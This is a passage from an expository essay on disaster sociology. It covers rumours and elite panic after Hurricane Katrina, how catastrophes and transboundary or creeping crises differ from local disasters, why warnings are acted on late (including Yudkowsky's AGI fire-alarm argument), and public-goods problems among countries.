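Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, and water covered about 80 percent of the city. More than a thousand people died in the region. Tens of thousands waited days for buses out of the Superdome stadium and the convention centre, in the heat and with too little food and water.

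Some people looted food, water and medicine, and others looted electronics, jewellery or guns. Witnesses saw police officers taking goods too. About 250 officers, roughly 15 percent of the force, were absent without permission, although many of them had lost their own homes. Their absence is one of the stronger counterexamples to the finding that key workers stay at their posts.

But the worst stories were mostly false. The mayor, Ray Nagin, and the police chief, Eddie Compass, spoke on national television of murder and the rape of babies in the Superdome, and news organisations around the world repeated their claims. A doctor arrived at the stadium with a refrigerated lorry, expecting about 200 bodies, but there were six. Reporters from the local newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, found that four had died of natural causes, one of a drug overdose and one in an apparent suicide. Four bodies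 were at the convention centre, and only one of those deaths looked like murder. The killings that officials described would have left more bodies, though some rapes may have gone unreported because victims had hardly anyone to report them to.

The stories affected what officials did. On 31 August, while people were still waiting on roofs, Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and deal with looting. Governor Kathleen Blanco warned that National Guard soldiers back from Iraq had their rifles "locked and loaded". Police from the suburb of Gretna blocked a bridge to people trying to walk out of the city. On 4 September, police officers on the Danziger Bridge shot six unarmed Black civilians and killed two of them, a teenager and a man with a mental disability. Officers then lied about the shootings, and several eventually went to prison.

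The Disaster Research Center also sent people to the region. In *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (2006), Havidán Rodríguez, Joseph Trainor and Quarantelli described how people improvised in hotels, hospitals, neighbourhoods and rescue teams, and concluded that helpful behaviour had far outweighed antisocial behaviour. In one working-class neighbourhood, eleven friends got their own families out and then stayed behind to search for survivors by boat. They called themselves the "Robin Hood Looters" because they took food and other supplies from abandoned buildings, but they agreed to take only what they needed.

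Rodríguez and his colleagues interviewed many people who had taken part in the response and had good reason to stress the helping. No one could count helpful and harmful acts across a flooded city. Using police records, the criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper found that burglary rose sharply after Katrina compared with earlier hurricanes in the same city. In SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, Quarantelli argued that Katrina strengthened the case for distinguishing catastrophes from disasters. Neighbouring towns were in ruins too, and most of the people and institutions that would normally have restored order had left or could not function. Even under those conditions, a striking number of the reported murders turned out not to have happened.

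### Elite panic

Katrina is the usual example of "elite panic", in which officials and other powerful people fear public disorder and act harmfully as a result. Clarke and Caron Chess, a specialist in risk communication, developed the idea in *Elites and Panic* (2008). They pointed out that people in authority almost always attribute panic to the public. They suggested that elites may fear that the public will panic, cause panic in others, or panic themselves. Panic among officials can have worse effects than panic among the public because officials command police forces and decide what information to release.

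There is good evidence that officials fear the public. For example, they have delayed warnings because they expected panic. Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, argues that such beliefs about panic gained ground after 11 September 2001, although the evacuation of the World Trade Center contradicted them. She thinks they suited security think tanks, the information technology industry and the defence establishment, which wanted more influence over emergency planning. If the public is likely to panic, it follows that experts should do the planning. These interests explain why the myths survive so much contrary evidence, but an organisation can benefit from a belief and still hold it sincerely.

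It is harder to show that elites themselves panic. Sociologists have long complained that people use the word too loosely, and by Quarantelli's definition an official who sends troops to stop imaginary looters is not panicking, because he is not fleeing or abandoning anyone. He may have made a bad decision with little information. In New Orleans the telephones were dead, some looting was real, and officials heard the same rumours as everyone else. Racism explains some of what happened better than fear alone, including the readiness to believe that a mostly Black crowd was killing people.

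Officials do not always overreact. The Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina, largely by letting local crews decide where to go. In Manhattan in 2001, Mike Day also chose to help the boats instead of enforcing the rules. Clarke and Chess worked from examples, and no one has counted how often officials overreact and how often they respond sensibly.

Such threats can be hard to judge during a disaster. After Hurricane Helene flooded western North Carolina in 2024, false claims spread that the federal emergency agency, FEMA, was seizing land and withholding aid. In October, the agency stopped going door to door in some areas because of a report that truckloads of armed militia were looking for its staff. There were no truckloads, but the local sheriff's office did arrest a man with a rifle who had made threats. It said he had acted alone. The agency resumed its visits within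 days. Its caution delayed help to some households, but the rumour was partly true, and the agency did not order anyone to shoot.

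## From local disaster to global crisis: what changes with scale

Hurricane Helene did enormous damage in western North Carolina but missed most of the United States, so repair crews, food and money could come from places that still had working roads and full shops. Nearly every town that disaster researchers have visited had the same advantage, which is easy to overlook until a disaster ruins the neighbouring towns too.

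### When the neighbours need help too

Quarantelli (2000), in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, listed four ways in which a catastrophe differs from a disaster. Six years later, in his essay on Katrina for the SSRC, he had six. In a catastrophe:

- the event destroys or damages most of the community's buildings, including those that the emergency services work from;
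- local officials cannot do their usual jobs, because they are dead, injured or out of contact, so outsiders have to take the lead;
- nearby communities cannot help;
- most everyday activities stop at once, from work and school to water and telephones;
- national news organisations cover the event for much longer than a disaster and check their stories less carefully;
- national leaders become directly involved, and a symbolic visit is no longer enough.

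Some of these criteria are more useful than others. The two that Quarantelli added after Katrina, on the media and politics, may describe the United States in 2005 as much as they describe catastrophes. For instance, he counted the Tangshan earthquake as a catastrophe even though foreign reporters could not get in to cover it.

The first criterion can also mislead. Quarantelli judged loss relative to the size of the place, so losing 50 homes might not be a disaster in a large city but would be catastrophic for a village. His example of how completely ordinary life can stop was Xenia, Ohio, where a tornado destroyed 39 percent of homes and severely damaged another 19 percent. But Xenia is close to Dayton, a much larger city that the tornado missed. A small town can lose most of its buildings and still have plenty of help within reach, so the criterion about nearby communities seems the most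 important.

People's ability to shelter their neighbors, for example, depends on how many homes remain usable. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, 4.9 percent of people in a Disaster Research Center survey said that the building they lived in was badly damaged. That left about 19 other households for each one in a badly damaged building, and people who had lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or heavily damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St Croix. Even if people there had been just as willing to take others in, most had no room.

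The same applies to organisations. When a large plant caught fire in Canada, 348 of them came, including 31 fire departments and at least 52 private organisations. This convergence is often a nuisance, but it also brings most of the equipment and trained staff. After Katrina, the small towns on the Mississippi coast could not turn to New Orleans, the nearest big city, as they normally would have, because it was under water. Towns in a stricken region may even compete with each other for whatever help arrives. Hurricane Mitch devastated several Central American countries at once in 1998, so much of the help had to come from outside the region.

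As the damaged area grows, help has to travel further and comes from people who know the place less well. If an event affects every country, no unaffected country is left to send help. Savitt and Montano (2026), in *Not All Disasters Are Disasters*, write that the usual "mass assault" of help never arrived during COVID-19 because every community had been affected. They add that the pandemic fits the catastrophe category imperfectly, since it left buildings standing and most local leaders in place. Even a worldwide event can peak at different times in different places, so places might still be able to help each other in turn.

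### People cope better than organisations

Quarantelli thought that people behave about as well in a catastrophe as in a smaller disaster. Survivors did most of the search and rescue after the 1988 earthquake in Armenia and the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, as is usual in disasters. He thought that catastrophes differed more from disasters in how organisations respond, and most in how whole societies do. In a catastrophe, organisations take longer to work out what has happened, pass on less accurate information and find it much harder to coordinate.

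Katrina is an extreme example. In 2004 the US government had opened a Homeland Security Operations Center, with a huge budget and hundreds of specialists, to collect information during crises. According to *The Transboundary Crisis* (Boin, 2018), reports that the levees had broken got lost in this centre, and federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that New Orleans was under water.

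In 2000 Quarantelli wrote that individuals would loot as rarely in catastrophes as in disasters, but he gave up this claim after Hurricane Katrina.

### Crises that cross borders

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. The first open measurements of the fallout came from Sweden, where officials were puzzled to find no source in their own country. Radiation later turned up in the vegetation that reindeer ate in the far north of Sweden. A catastrophe has a visible damaged centre, however large, but Swedish officials had detected a dangerous substance without knowing where it came from. It is hard to see how a local emergency planner could have prepared for this.

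Chernobyl was one of the cases that led Quarantelli, Lagadec and Boin to ask, in *A Heuristic Approach to Future Disasters and Crises*, whether a new kind of crisis had appeared. Patrick Lagadec, a French crisis researcher, had already written about "social ruptures", and the three called the new type "trans-system social ruptures". Researchers now usually call them transboundary crises. The paper's two main examples both date from 2003.

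The first was SARS, a new respiratory disease that apparently passed from animals to people in southern China in the winter of 2002–2003. It spread through Hong Kong and Southeast Asia and then to other continents. An infected passenger could complete a flight before symptoms appeared. At least 774 people died, 44 of them in Canada, where most cases were in Toronto. Thousands of people there went into quarantine, and hospitals postponed nearly all but the most urgent treatment. Schools closed and tourists stayed away. An official inquiry found that the many organisations involved had coordinated poorly and argued about who was responsible for what.

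The second was the SoBig.F computer virus, which spread in August 2003. It carried its own program for sending email, so each infected computer could send it to others. Quarantelli and colleagues cite estimates that it infected the computers of about 20 million people in China and that about three quarters of the world's email messages carried it. Companies and public bodies first fought it separately, then gradually developed an informal network for sharing information.

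From these and other cases they derived six features, having started with about a dozen:

- The crisis crosses national borders and also moves between sectors, such as health, transport and business.
- It spreads very fast, and news of it spreads almost as fast.
- At first nobody knows clearly where it came from or how much harm it could do.
- The number of possible victims is open-ended.
- Local communities have no obvious solution, so international organisations become involved early.
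- People improvise a great deal, often through informal networks that outsiders find hard to see.

Quarantelli and his colleagues meant these as the features of a pure case, which real crises would match only in part. Uncertainty and improvisation are also common after tornadoes, so on these features local disasters and larger crises differ only in degree. The origin of a crisis may also be unclear only to some people, since the operators at Chernobyl, for example, knew which reactor had exploded.

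The two main cases also differ in that SARS was a consensus crisis, since nobody wanted the disease to spread, while someone wrote SoBig.F deliberately. A list that covers both helps describe how a crisis travels, but it leaves out whether someone is trying to make it worse. SARS also weakens the claim that local solutions fail. Health authorities largely stopped it by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, old measures that local hospitals and health departments carried out. These measures worked partly because people with SARS were most infectious after they became ill, and a disease that spreads before people feel ill is much harder to stop this way. Even so, Toronto needed information from Hong Kong and Guangdong to know what its hospitals were dealing with.

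Boin attributes the speed of such crises to the connections between modern systems. Societies link transport, energy, finance and communications to make them cheaper and faster, but failures can spread through the same links as goods and data. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, he adds that complicated systems are hard for even their operators to understand, so a fault may spread to other systems before anyone notices it.

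His later list of features includes the absence of a "Ground Zero" around which to organise. A disaster within one country can also lack such a site. During the ice storm that cut off electricity across much of eastern Canada in 1998, many police officers were baffled because there was no scene for them to go to. After a tornado, people who want to help can drive towards the damage, and organisations that have never met find each other there, but a transboundary crisis may have no such meeting place.

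Governments normally handle a problem that crosses departments by negotiating or by putting one body in charge. Boin thinks both methods work badly here. Departments cannot easily negotiate when nobody knows which of them are involved or has time to find out, and national governments are reluctant to give an international body authority over them.

### Crises without a moment of impact

A transboundary crisis may begin suddenly or build up over years. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) is about the slow-building kind. It starts from an older classification by Boin and Paul 't Hart that sorts crises by how they begin and end.

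| | Ends quickly | Ends slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins quickly** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Begins slowly** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

A tornado would usually be a fast-burning crisis. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, which began on a specific night and led to almost twenty years of litigation, would be a long-shadow crisis.

Boin and colleagues define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or to the systems people need to live. It develops over time and space, and smaller events foreshadow it. Attention to it varies, and authorities do not deal with it adequately. The danger and the attention it gets can therefore change separately. In the early 1980s, for example, many Americans were dying of AIDS while politicians said little about it. According to Boin and colleagues, the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after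 the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

They also count climate change and the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people notice mainly as separate outbreaks in hospitals. Forest fires in Sweden, unusually warm summers and flooded islands in the Indian Ocean are what they call "small bangs" from climate change. People can deal with each of these well and still do nothing about the underlying cause. Success may even make matters worse, because interest in the larger problem tends to fade once a fire is out.

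A slow crisis gives governments time to act, but only if they realise they need to. The delay also makes officials more likely to be blamed afterwards, since they cannot easily claim they had no warning. Boin and colleagues fear that several such crises could gradually erode trust in public institutions, and governments need that trust when they ask people to change their behaviour.

A weakness of the creeping crisis concept is that its definition includes inadequate action by the authorities, so a threat they handled well would not qualify. The smaller events that foreshadow a crisis are also much easier to recognise once it has arrived. Boin and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a creeping crisis differs from a long-standing social problem. Their examples include organised crime in the Netherlands, migration to Europe and the collection of personal data, which have little in common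 except that people worried about them for years. The term is most useful for pointing out that some dangers, unlike a tornado, have no moment of impact that makes people drop what they are doing to help.

### The seven conditions beyond the local disaster

Dynes and Quarantelli drew their seven conditions from local natural disasters. The table applies them to a tornado in one American town, the first months of a new infectious disease that reaches most countries within weeks, and climate change. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured the conditions in all three cases.

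| Condition | Tornado | Fast global outbreak | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from outside | Yes | Partly | No |
| People can see and identify the danger | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People agree on priorities | Yes | At first | No |
| Problems are urgent and solutions fairly obvious | Yes | Urgent, but solutions uncertain | Main solution known, but urgency disputed |
| Attention shifts to the present | Yes | At first | No |
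| Social distinctions weaken | Partly | Slightly | No |
| People identify more strongly with the community | Yes | Partly | Slightly |

In a local disaster such as a tornado, the danger comes from outside the community and no resident causes it. Residents don't cause a new virus either, but they pass it on, so a neighbour may be a source of danger as well as a fellow victim. People may also blame the country where the first cases appeared, or anyone who seems to come from there. Climate change results mainly from the power stations, vehicles, farms and factories that people use every day. For a small island state that emits very little, however, the danger does come from elsewhere. That could unite the islanders, but it would set them against the countries that emit most.

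**People can see and identify the danger.** This is partly true of both pandemics and climate change. A virus is invisible, and in the first weeks doctors may not know what is making their patients ill. Full hospitals and a laboratory test later make the danger much easier to identify. Scientists know the cause of climate change well, but people see a flood or a heatwave, and linking either to climate change takes statistics. Someone who counts only direct observation could reasonably answer "no" in both cases.

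**People agree on priorities.** Saving lives comes first in an outbreak too, and this may be enough for the first weeks. But the measures that save lives also harm other people. In Toronto, hospitals postponed some patients' operations to help contain SARS. Digging a neighbour out of a collapsed house rarely harms a third person in this way. People disagree about priorities from the beginning with climate change, because cutting emissions competes with cheap energy, existing jobs and economic growth in poor countries.

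In a local disaster, problems are urgent and solutions fairly obvious. A new disease is also urgent, but at first nobody knows which treatments or restrictions will work. With climate change, people have known for decades that the main remedy is to emit less, but one more year of delay never looks disastrous, and they disagree about how to cut emissions.

**Disasters shift people's attention to the present.** An outbreak makes people focus on the next few days, but they can't do that for a year. School exams, rent and old political disputes become concerns again before the disease has gone. Savitt and Montano suggest that the response to a tornado is too short for destructive behaviour to develop on a large scale, and that COVID-19 may have changed from a consensus event into a conflict event. Climate policy requires people to accept costs now for benefits that will mostly come later, so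 it depends on the worry about the future that a disaster pushes aside.

Social distinctions weaken in a local disaster, although even a tornado is harder on people in mobile homes than on their neighbours. Anyone can catch a new virus, but the risk of dying may vary greatly with age, and some people can work at home while others have to go out. Climate change is more unequal still, because many of the people most exposed to it have contributed least to causing it.

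**People identify more strongly with the community.** After a tornado almost anyone can pass bricks along a line and see the pile get smaller. An outbreak is just as dramatic, but the most useful thing many people can do is stay at home, where nobody sees them doing it. They also can't see the infections they have prevented. A household that cuts its emissions has even less to show for it, and the community that benefits is the whole world. (Countries have a similar problem, which gives them a reason to leave the effort to others.)

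The conditions have no weights, so adding up the entries would not mean much, but the general pattern is clearer than any single entry. An outbreak stays urgent and dramatic but loses several other conditions as the months pass. Climate change meets almost none of the seven. When a flood made worse by climate change hits a town, however, most of the conditions are present again, and residents are likely to help each other as people do in other floods. Their solidarity is a response to the flood and need not extend to reducing emissions.

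### Is scale the cause?

The seven conditions in the table mostly concern where a danger comes from, how visible it is and how long it lasts, rather than whether it is worldwide. The oil spill that divided Cordova was local, but it lacked several of them. Quarantelli and his colleagues also discuss a worldwide threat that would meet most of them, an asteroid or comet on course for the Earth. It would come from outside every community, astronomers could identify it, and nobody could think it could wait another year. People could still quarrel over which coasts to evacuate and who would take in the evacuees. No one has seen how people would respond to such a threat, so the example only shows that a threat's size and the seven conditions can vary separately.

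A large enough disaster leaves no unaffected places to send help. Such help is not among the seven conditions, probably because almost every community that Dynes and Quarantelli studied had it. They were explaining why people in a stricken town did not fight each other, not whether the town had enough food and medical staff. A large asteroid impact could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests in many countries. People might then be willing to share and still not have enough, and a long shortage could turn them against each other.

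### The experts' own pessimism

Quarantelli and his colleagues worried that people who study disasters learn to expect the worst. They borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" for the way an occupation can make its members see only what they expect. They wrote that disaster researchers are good at discounting popular myths but also look hard for problems and tend to overstate worst cases. News organisations add to this because they seldom report that nothing happened.

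One example Quarantelli and his colleagues used was the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the date as 1900, and experts around the world warned of failures in banks, power grids and transport. Very little went wrong. Quarantelli and his colleagues call Y2K a fiasco, but the evidence is mixed. Companies and governments had spent enormous sums on repairing software, which must have prevented some failures. But countries that had done much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that the warnings were also exaggerated.

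Some places have recovered from disasters faster than expected. Scientists thought the land around Mount St Helens would take centuries to recover from the 1980 eruption, but the original species of plants and animals had returned 25 years later. Some people thought the centre of Hiroshima would remain rubble for decades after the atomic bomb of 1945, but it is now part of a busy city. However, Hiroshima had a great deal of help from the rest of Japan and beyond, so it is weak evidence about how a city would recover if there were no unaffected places to help it.

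Quarantelli and his colleagues suggested that someone should collect researchers' past predictions and compare them with what happened. Their own chapter would get a mixed score. They thought a major disaster involving genetically modified organisms was probably only a matter of time, and none has happened yet. They also discussed the fear of a bird flu pandemic, which in the worst forecasts would kill perhaps 30 percent of the world's population. That pandemic has not happened, but in 2020 a relative of the SARS virus caused a much less deadly one.

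## Why warnings about unfamiliar dangers are acted on late

Experts sometimes warn of dangers that never arrive, so people have good reason to check a warning before they act on it. Checking takes time, and it takes longer when nobody nearby has experienced the danger before. People are much more likely to respond too late than to panic.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

In 1990 Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed the research on public warnings and described the steps that people go through before they act. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry set out a similar process as questions that people ask themselves, beginning with whether there is a real threat. For a family living near a river, the steps might look like this:

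- They hear that the river will flood, or see the water rising.
- They understand the message, including when the water will come and how deep it will be.
- They believe it.
- They decide that it applies to their own house.
- They confirm it by ringing relatives, watching the neighbours or turning on the television.
- They act, provided they know what to do and are able to do it.

The steps can repeat or happen in a different order. In *COVID-19 and Disaster Research*, Tierney describes people repeatedly seeking new information from more than one source and changing what they do as the danger changes. Much of this checking is the milling that Turner and Killian saw in crowds.

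A person can get stuck at any step. Someone who distrusts the weather service may understand every word of a warning and not believe it. Tierney writes that people at risk must believe that whoever issues a warning puts their welfare first. She adds that officials should say at the start that their advice will probably change, since a correction may otherwise look like incompetence. Someone who has no car, or who would lose a day's pay by leaving, may get stuck at the last step, which to an outsider looks the same as ignoring the warning.

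On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. The sirens had first sounded more than 20 minutes before it touched down. The National Weather Service later interviewed nearly 100 people there and found that most had not taken shelter at the first warning. They looked outside, turned on the television or waited for another sign. Sirens in Joplin had often sounded without a tornado following, so waiting had usually done no harm.

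People can hesitate even inside a burning building, as the audience at the Beverly Hills Supper Club did. Katja Grace (2021), who studies forecasts about AI, describes a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979. Ten people in the restaurant died, and everyone else in the eight-floor building escaped. By some accounts, diners wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill before leaving. Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports this explanation.

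An unfamiliar danger makes several of the steps in responding to a warning harder. Nearly everyone may hear about a new disease within days, but few can judge what it means for them. People turn to their neighbours for confirmation, but the neighbours know no more than they do.

### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested what happens when people who are all unsure look to each other. The podcast Skeptoid traces their interest to cases like the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which newspapers reported that many neighbours had witnessed and ignored. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, white smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session after six minutes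 if nobody had reported the smoke.

Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors told to ignore it did. In a third version, eight groups of three real students filled in the questionnaire together. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98 percent of such groups, but somebody did in only three of the eight. In the other five, the students stayed in the room even when the smoke made them cough.

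Latané and Darley thought that each student took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. Grace suggests instead that people may suspect a fire but dislike looking frightened in front of others, which she calls "fear shame". The students who stayed said they had not thought the smoke came from a fire, which fits the first explanation, but people seldom admit to having been embarrassed. The difference matters in practice because clearer information would help people who had misread the danger, while people who were embarrassed would need somebody else to move first.

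Eight groups is a small sample, and the students were strangers with no reason to look after each other. Grace describes a filmed rerun in which a fire alarm also rang. A woman alone in the room jumped up to investigate, whereas people surrounded by actors stayed where they were. The film is weak evidence, though, because it was made to demonstrate a famous result.

In 2011 Peter Fischer and his colleagues combined more than 100 comparisons of people who witnessed an emergency alone or with others. On average, people were less likely to help when others were present, but the effect was smaller when the emergency was dangerous. Skeptoid cites a study of video recordings of real conflicts in several countries, in which bystanders usually stepped in and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were present.

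These results suggest that being in a group discourages people from acting mainly while the danger is ambiguous. The passengers on the London trains in 2005 could not have mistaken a bomb for anything harmless, and they began helping each other at once. A street fight is also fairly easy to recognise. But smoke from a vent might be steam, and early reports of a distant epidemic or a new technology's dangers are at least as easy to explain away.

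### Towns that know what to do

Some towns have been through the whole warning sequence many times. Dennis Wenger and Jack Weller of the Disaster Research Center used the term "disaster subculture" for what such a town has learned and passes on to newcomers. FoAM's *Disaster Subcultures*, a reader's notes on their work, quotes their example of Marietta, Ohio, where residents soon tell new arrivals that it is a flood town.

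Part of a disaster subculture is practical knowledge. In a flood town, this might include which road floods first and when to carry a shop's stock upstairs. The rest is beliefs and stories about the river and how earlier floods turned out. Wenger and Weller thought a subculture was likely to develop where disasters recurred and people expected more of them, where there was some warning beforehand, and where the damage mattered to many parts of the community. They also found that in places without one, some of the organisations that a disaster would involve did not see preparing for it as their job.

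The same experience can make people overconfident. Residents may treat floods as a nuisance, or even as a carnival in which everybody turns out to fight the river. Some defy the river by refusing to evacuate. After coping with twenty floods, residents may be slow to recognize one that is different.

Stories can sometimes substitute for experience. In December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami reached the Indonesian island of Simeulue about ten minutes after the earthquake. It destroyed many houses, but only seven of about 78,000 people died. Hardly anyone alive had seen the tsunami of 1907, but the islanders had handed down stories about it and knew to run uphill when the ground shook for a long time. Simeulue also has hills close to the shore, unlike the city of Banda Aceh. The stories worked because the right response was simple and because a tsunami had already happened there, whereas people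 have no such stories about a danger that has never occurred.

### Learning from experience and from description

People who have neither experienced a danger nor heard stories about it depend on what experts tell them. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) tries to explain why climate scientists worried so much more than the public. She argues that people protect themselves when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do.

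She compares parents and doctors deciding about a childhood vaccine. Parents read that up to one child in 1,000 will have a high fever afterwards and about one in 14,000 will have seizures, and some then refuse the vaccine. Doctors have the same figures but also remember thousands of children who had no trouble.

Weber and two colleagues tested this difference with two decks of cards. One deck always paid the same amount, and the other was a gamble with the same average payment. In one experiment, people drew from the decks for as long as they liked before choosing the one that would decide their payment. In another, people saw charts that gave the odds.

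| Certain payment | Gamble | Chose the certain payment after drawing cards | Chose the certain payment after seeing the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

The largest difference is in the third row, where the gamble had a one in ten chance of paying nothing. People who saw the odds mostly avoided that risk, while people who had drawn cards mostly accepted it. Someone who draws a few cards may never draw the rare bad one, or may have drawn it some time ago, and people give more weight to recent outcomes. The theory also implies that people will overreact for a while after a rare event. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth row also has a large difference and neither of its outcomes is rare.

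These experiments show that uneventful experience is reassuring. They do not show that people ignore dangers they have only read about, since the written odds made people more cautious in the third row and in the case of the vaccine. Weber's argument also depends on the claim that feelings usually prevail when they conflict with analysis. The climate had changed too little to frighten most people, so their experience outweighed the scientists' figures. In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010), Weber adds that a slow change in average conditions is hard to detect from personal experience.

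In a laboratory study of climate risk by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who read about the consequences took more risks when those consequences came late rather than early, and when the cost was small. People who learned about the consequences by experience showed neither effect.

Weber expected a catastrophe such as a serious hurricane to change people's minds if they connected it with global warming. Surveys of flood victims show why she added that condition. In 2008, Lorraine Whitmarsh reported that people in southern England who had suffered flooding differed very little in their views of climate change from those who had not. Many of the victims saw flooding as a separate problem. Three years later, Alexa Spence and her colleagues surveyed 1,822 people across Britain and found that those who had experienced flooding were more concerned about climate change and more willing to save energy.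 People may have become more familiar with the connection between floods and climate between the two surveys. But those already worried about the climate may also have been more likely to notice and remember a flood, so the later survey does not prove that flooding changed their minds.

Frightening people also has drawbacks. Weber cites an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worries about weather, politics and prices before and after receiving an unfavourable seasonal forecast. They became more worried about the weather and less worried about politics, although nothing political had changed. She calls this a "finite pool of worry". She also found that farmers concerned about global warming tended to make only one change, such as to their irrigation or the way they sold their crops. She thinks the first change relieves the worry that prompted it. It may also have reduced the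 risk enough that a second change was not worth the money.

### The fire alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke-filled room to a danger that nobody had experienced, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. Yudkowsky believed that it could destroy humanity, and that many researchers were putting off work on the problem until some clear sign showed that AGI was near.

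Yudkowsky pointed out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. People still leave the building when an alarm rings. His explanation was that everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected every sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to resemble the smoke. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought rather than that AGI was closer.

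Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These two cases are selected, and Yudkowsky conceded that people had also said "fifty years" when they were right. He argued that a confident estimate feels the same whether it is right or wrong.

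A survey of 352 AI researchers partly supported him. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, but even odds that they would be able to do every task within 44. A reader of the essay noted that the researchers who gave the longer estimate had first answered questions about easier jobs, which may have made their last estimate later.

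The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, quoted his conclusion that people must either act despite their uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much. He suggested that they examine their reluctance by imagining that everyone agreed on the probability of AGI and on what to do about it. If they would then feel ready to act, their hesitation had more to do with other people's opinions than with the evidence.

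Grace agreed with much of this but not with his account of alarms. People often ignore real alarms, or wait for someone in authority to tell them to leave. She thought concern about most dangers grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering spread this way, without any single event that convinced everybody. She also warned against treating the absence of an alarm as a reason to act, because that reasoning would justify urgent action on almost any feared danger, including those that turn out to cause little harm, like the millennium bug.

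A comment on *Beyond fire alarms* on the forum LessWrong accepted that most risks have no alarm, but argued that this is the problem, because nothing then brings people to act together. This seems fair for dangers that leave little time. Concern about the ozone layer could build over years, but a fast outbreak may spread widely before people finish discussing it.

Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and there was no such agreement. Yudkowsky also predicted that the heads of major AI laboratories would go on dismissing the danger almost to the end, but in May 2023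 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The public has also become more worried. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The question covers lost jobs and faked videos as well as catastrophe, so it does not show how many people fear what Yudkowsky feared. It also reveals little about the later steps of the warning sequence, because someone worried about AI may have no idea what to do.

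Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that children learn at school what to do when a fire alarm rings. Fire drills teach them some of what residents of a flood town learn from floods, without a fire. Grace likewise stresses that people build alarms. Somebody decides how much smoke should set one off in advance, when nobody is embarrassed to be cautious, and somebody with authority requires everyone to leave. The rule depends on the judgement of the people who wrote it, and frequent false alarms can weaken it, as the sirens in Joplin show. It also works best in a school or an office, where one authority can tell everyone to go.

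## Why countries under a shared threat hold back

No authority can order countries to act on a warning. A government may believe the warning and want to avert the danger, but still prefer that other governments pay to do so. Economists treat this as a problem of public goods, which are benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for them.

### Who gains from a contribution

Suppose a contribution costs the contributor c and produces a total benefit B, which N parties share equally. The contributor gets back only B/N, so contributing is in its self-interest only when B/N is greater than c. If c is greater than B/N but smaller than B, every contribution makes the group as a whole better off and the contributor worse off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, although both do worse if both betray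 than if neither does.

The table uses c = 1 and B = 5.

| | 4 countries | 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| One country's share of each contribution | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Its gain or loss from contributing | +0.25 | −0.95 |
| Its result if every country contributes | 4 | 4 |
| Its result if it alone holds back | 3.75 | 4.95 |
| Its result if no country contributes | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a country does better by contributing when there are four countries and by holding back when there are a hundred, even though a contribution is just as useful in both cases. The hundred may therefore all end up with nothing when each could have had 4. This can happen even if no government is callous or badly informed.

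In practice, countries do not benefit equally. A country that receives a quarter of the total benefit would gain 1.25 from its own contribution even in a world of a hundred countries, so it would contribute even if no other country did. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large members of a group therefore tend to bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

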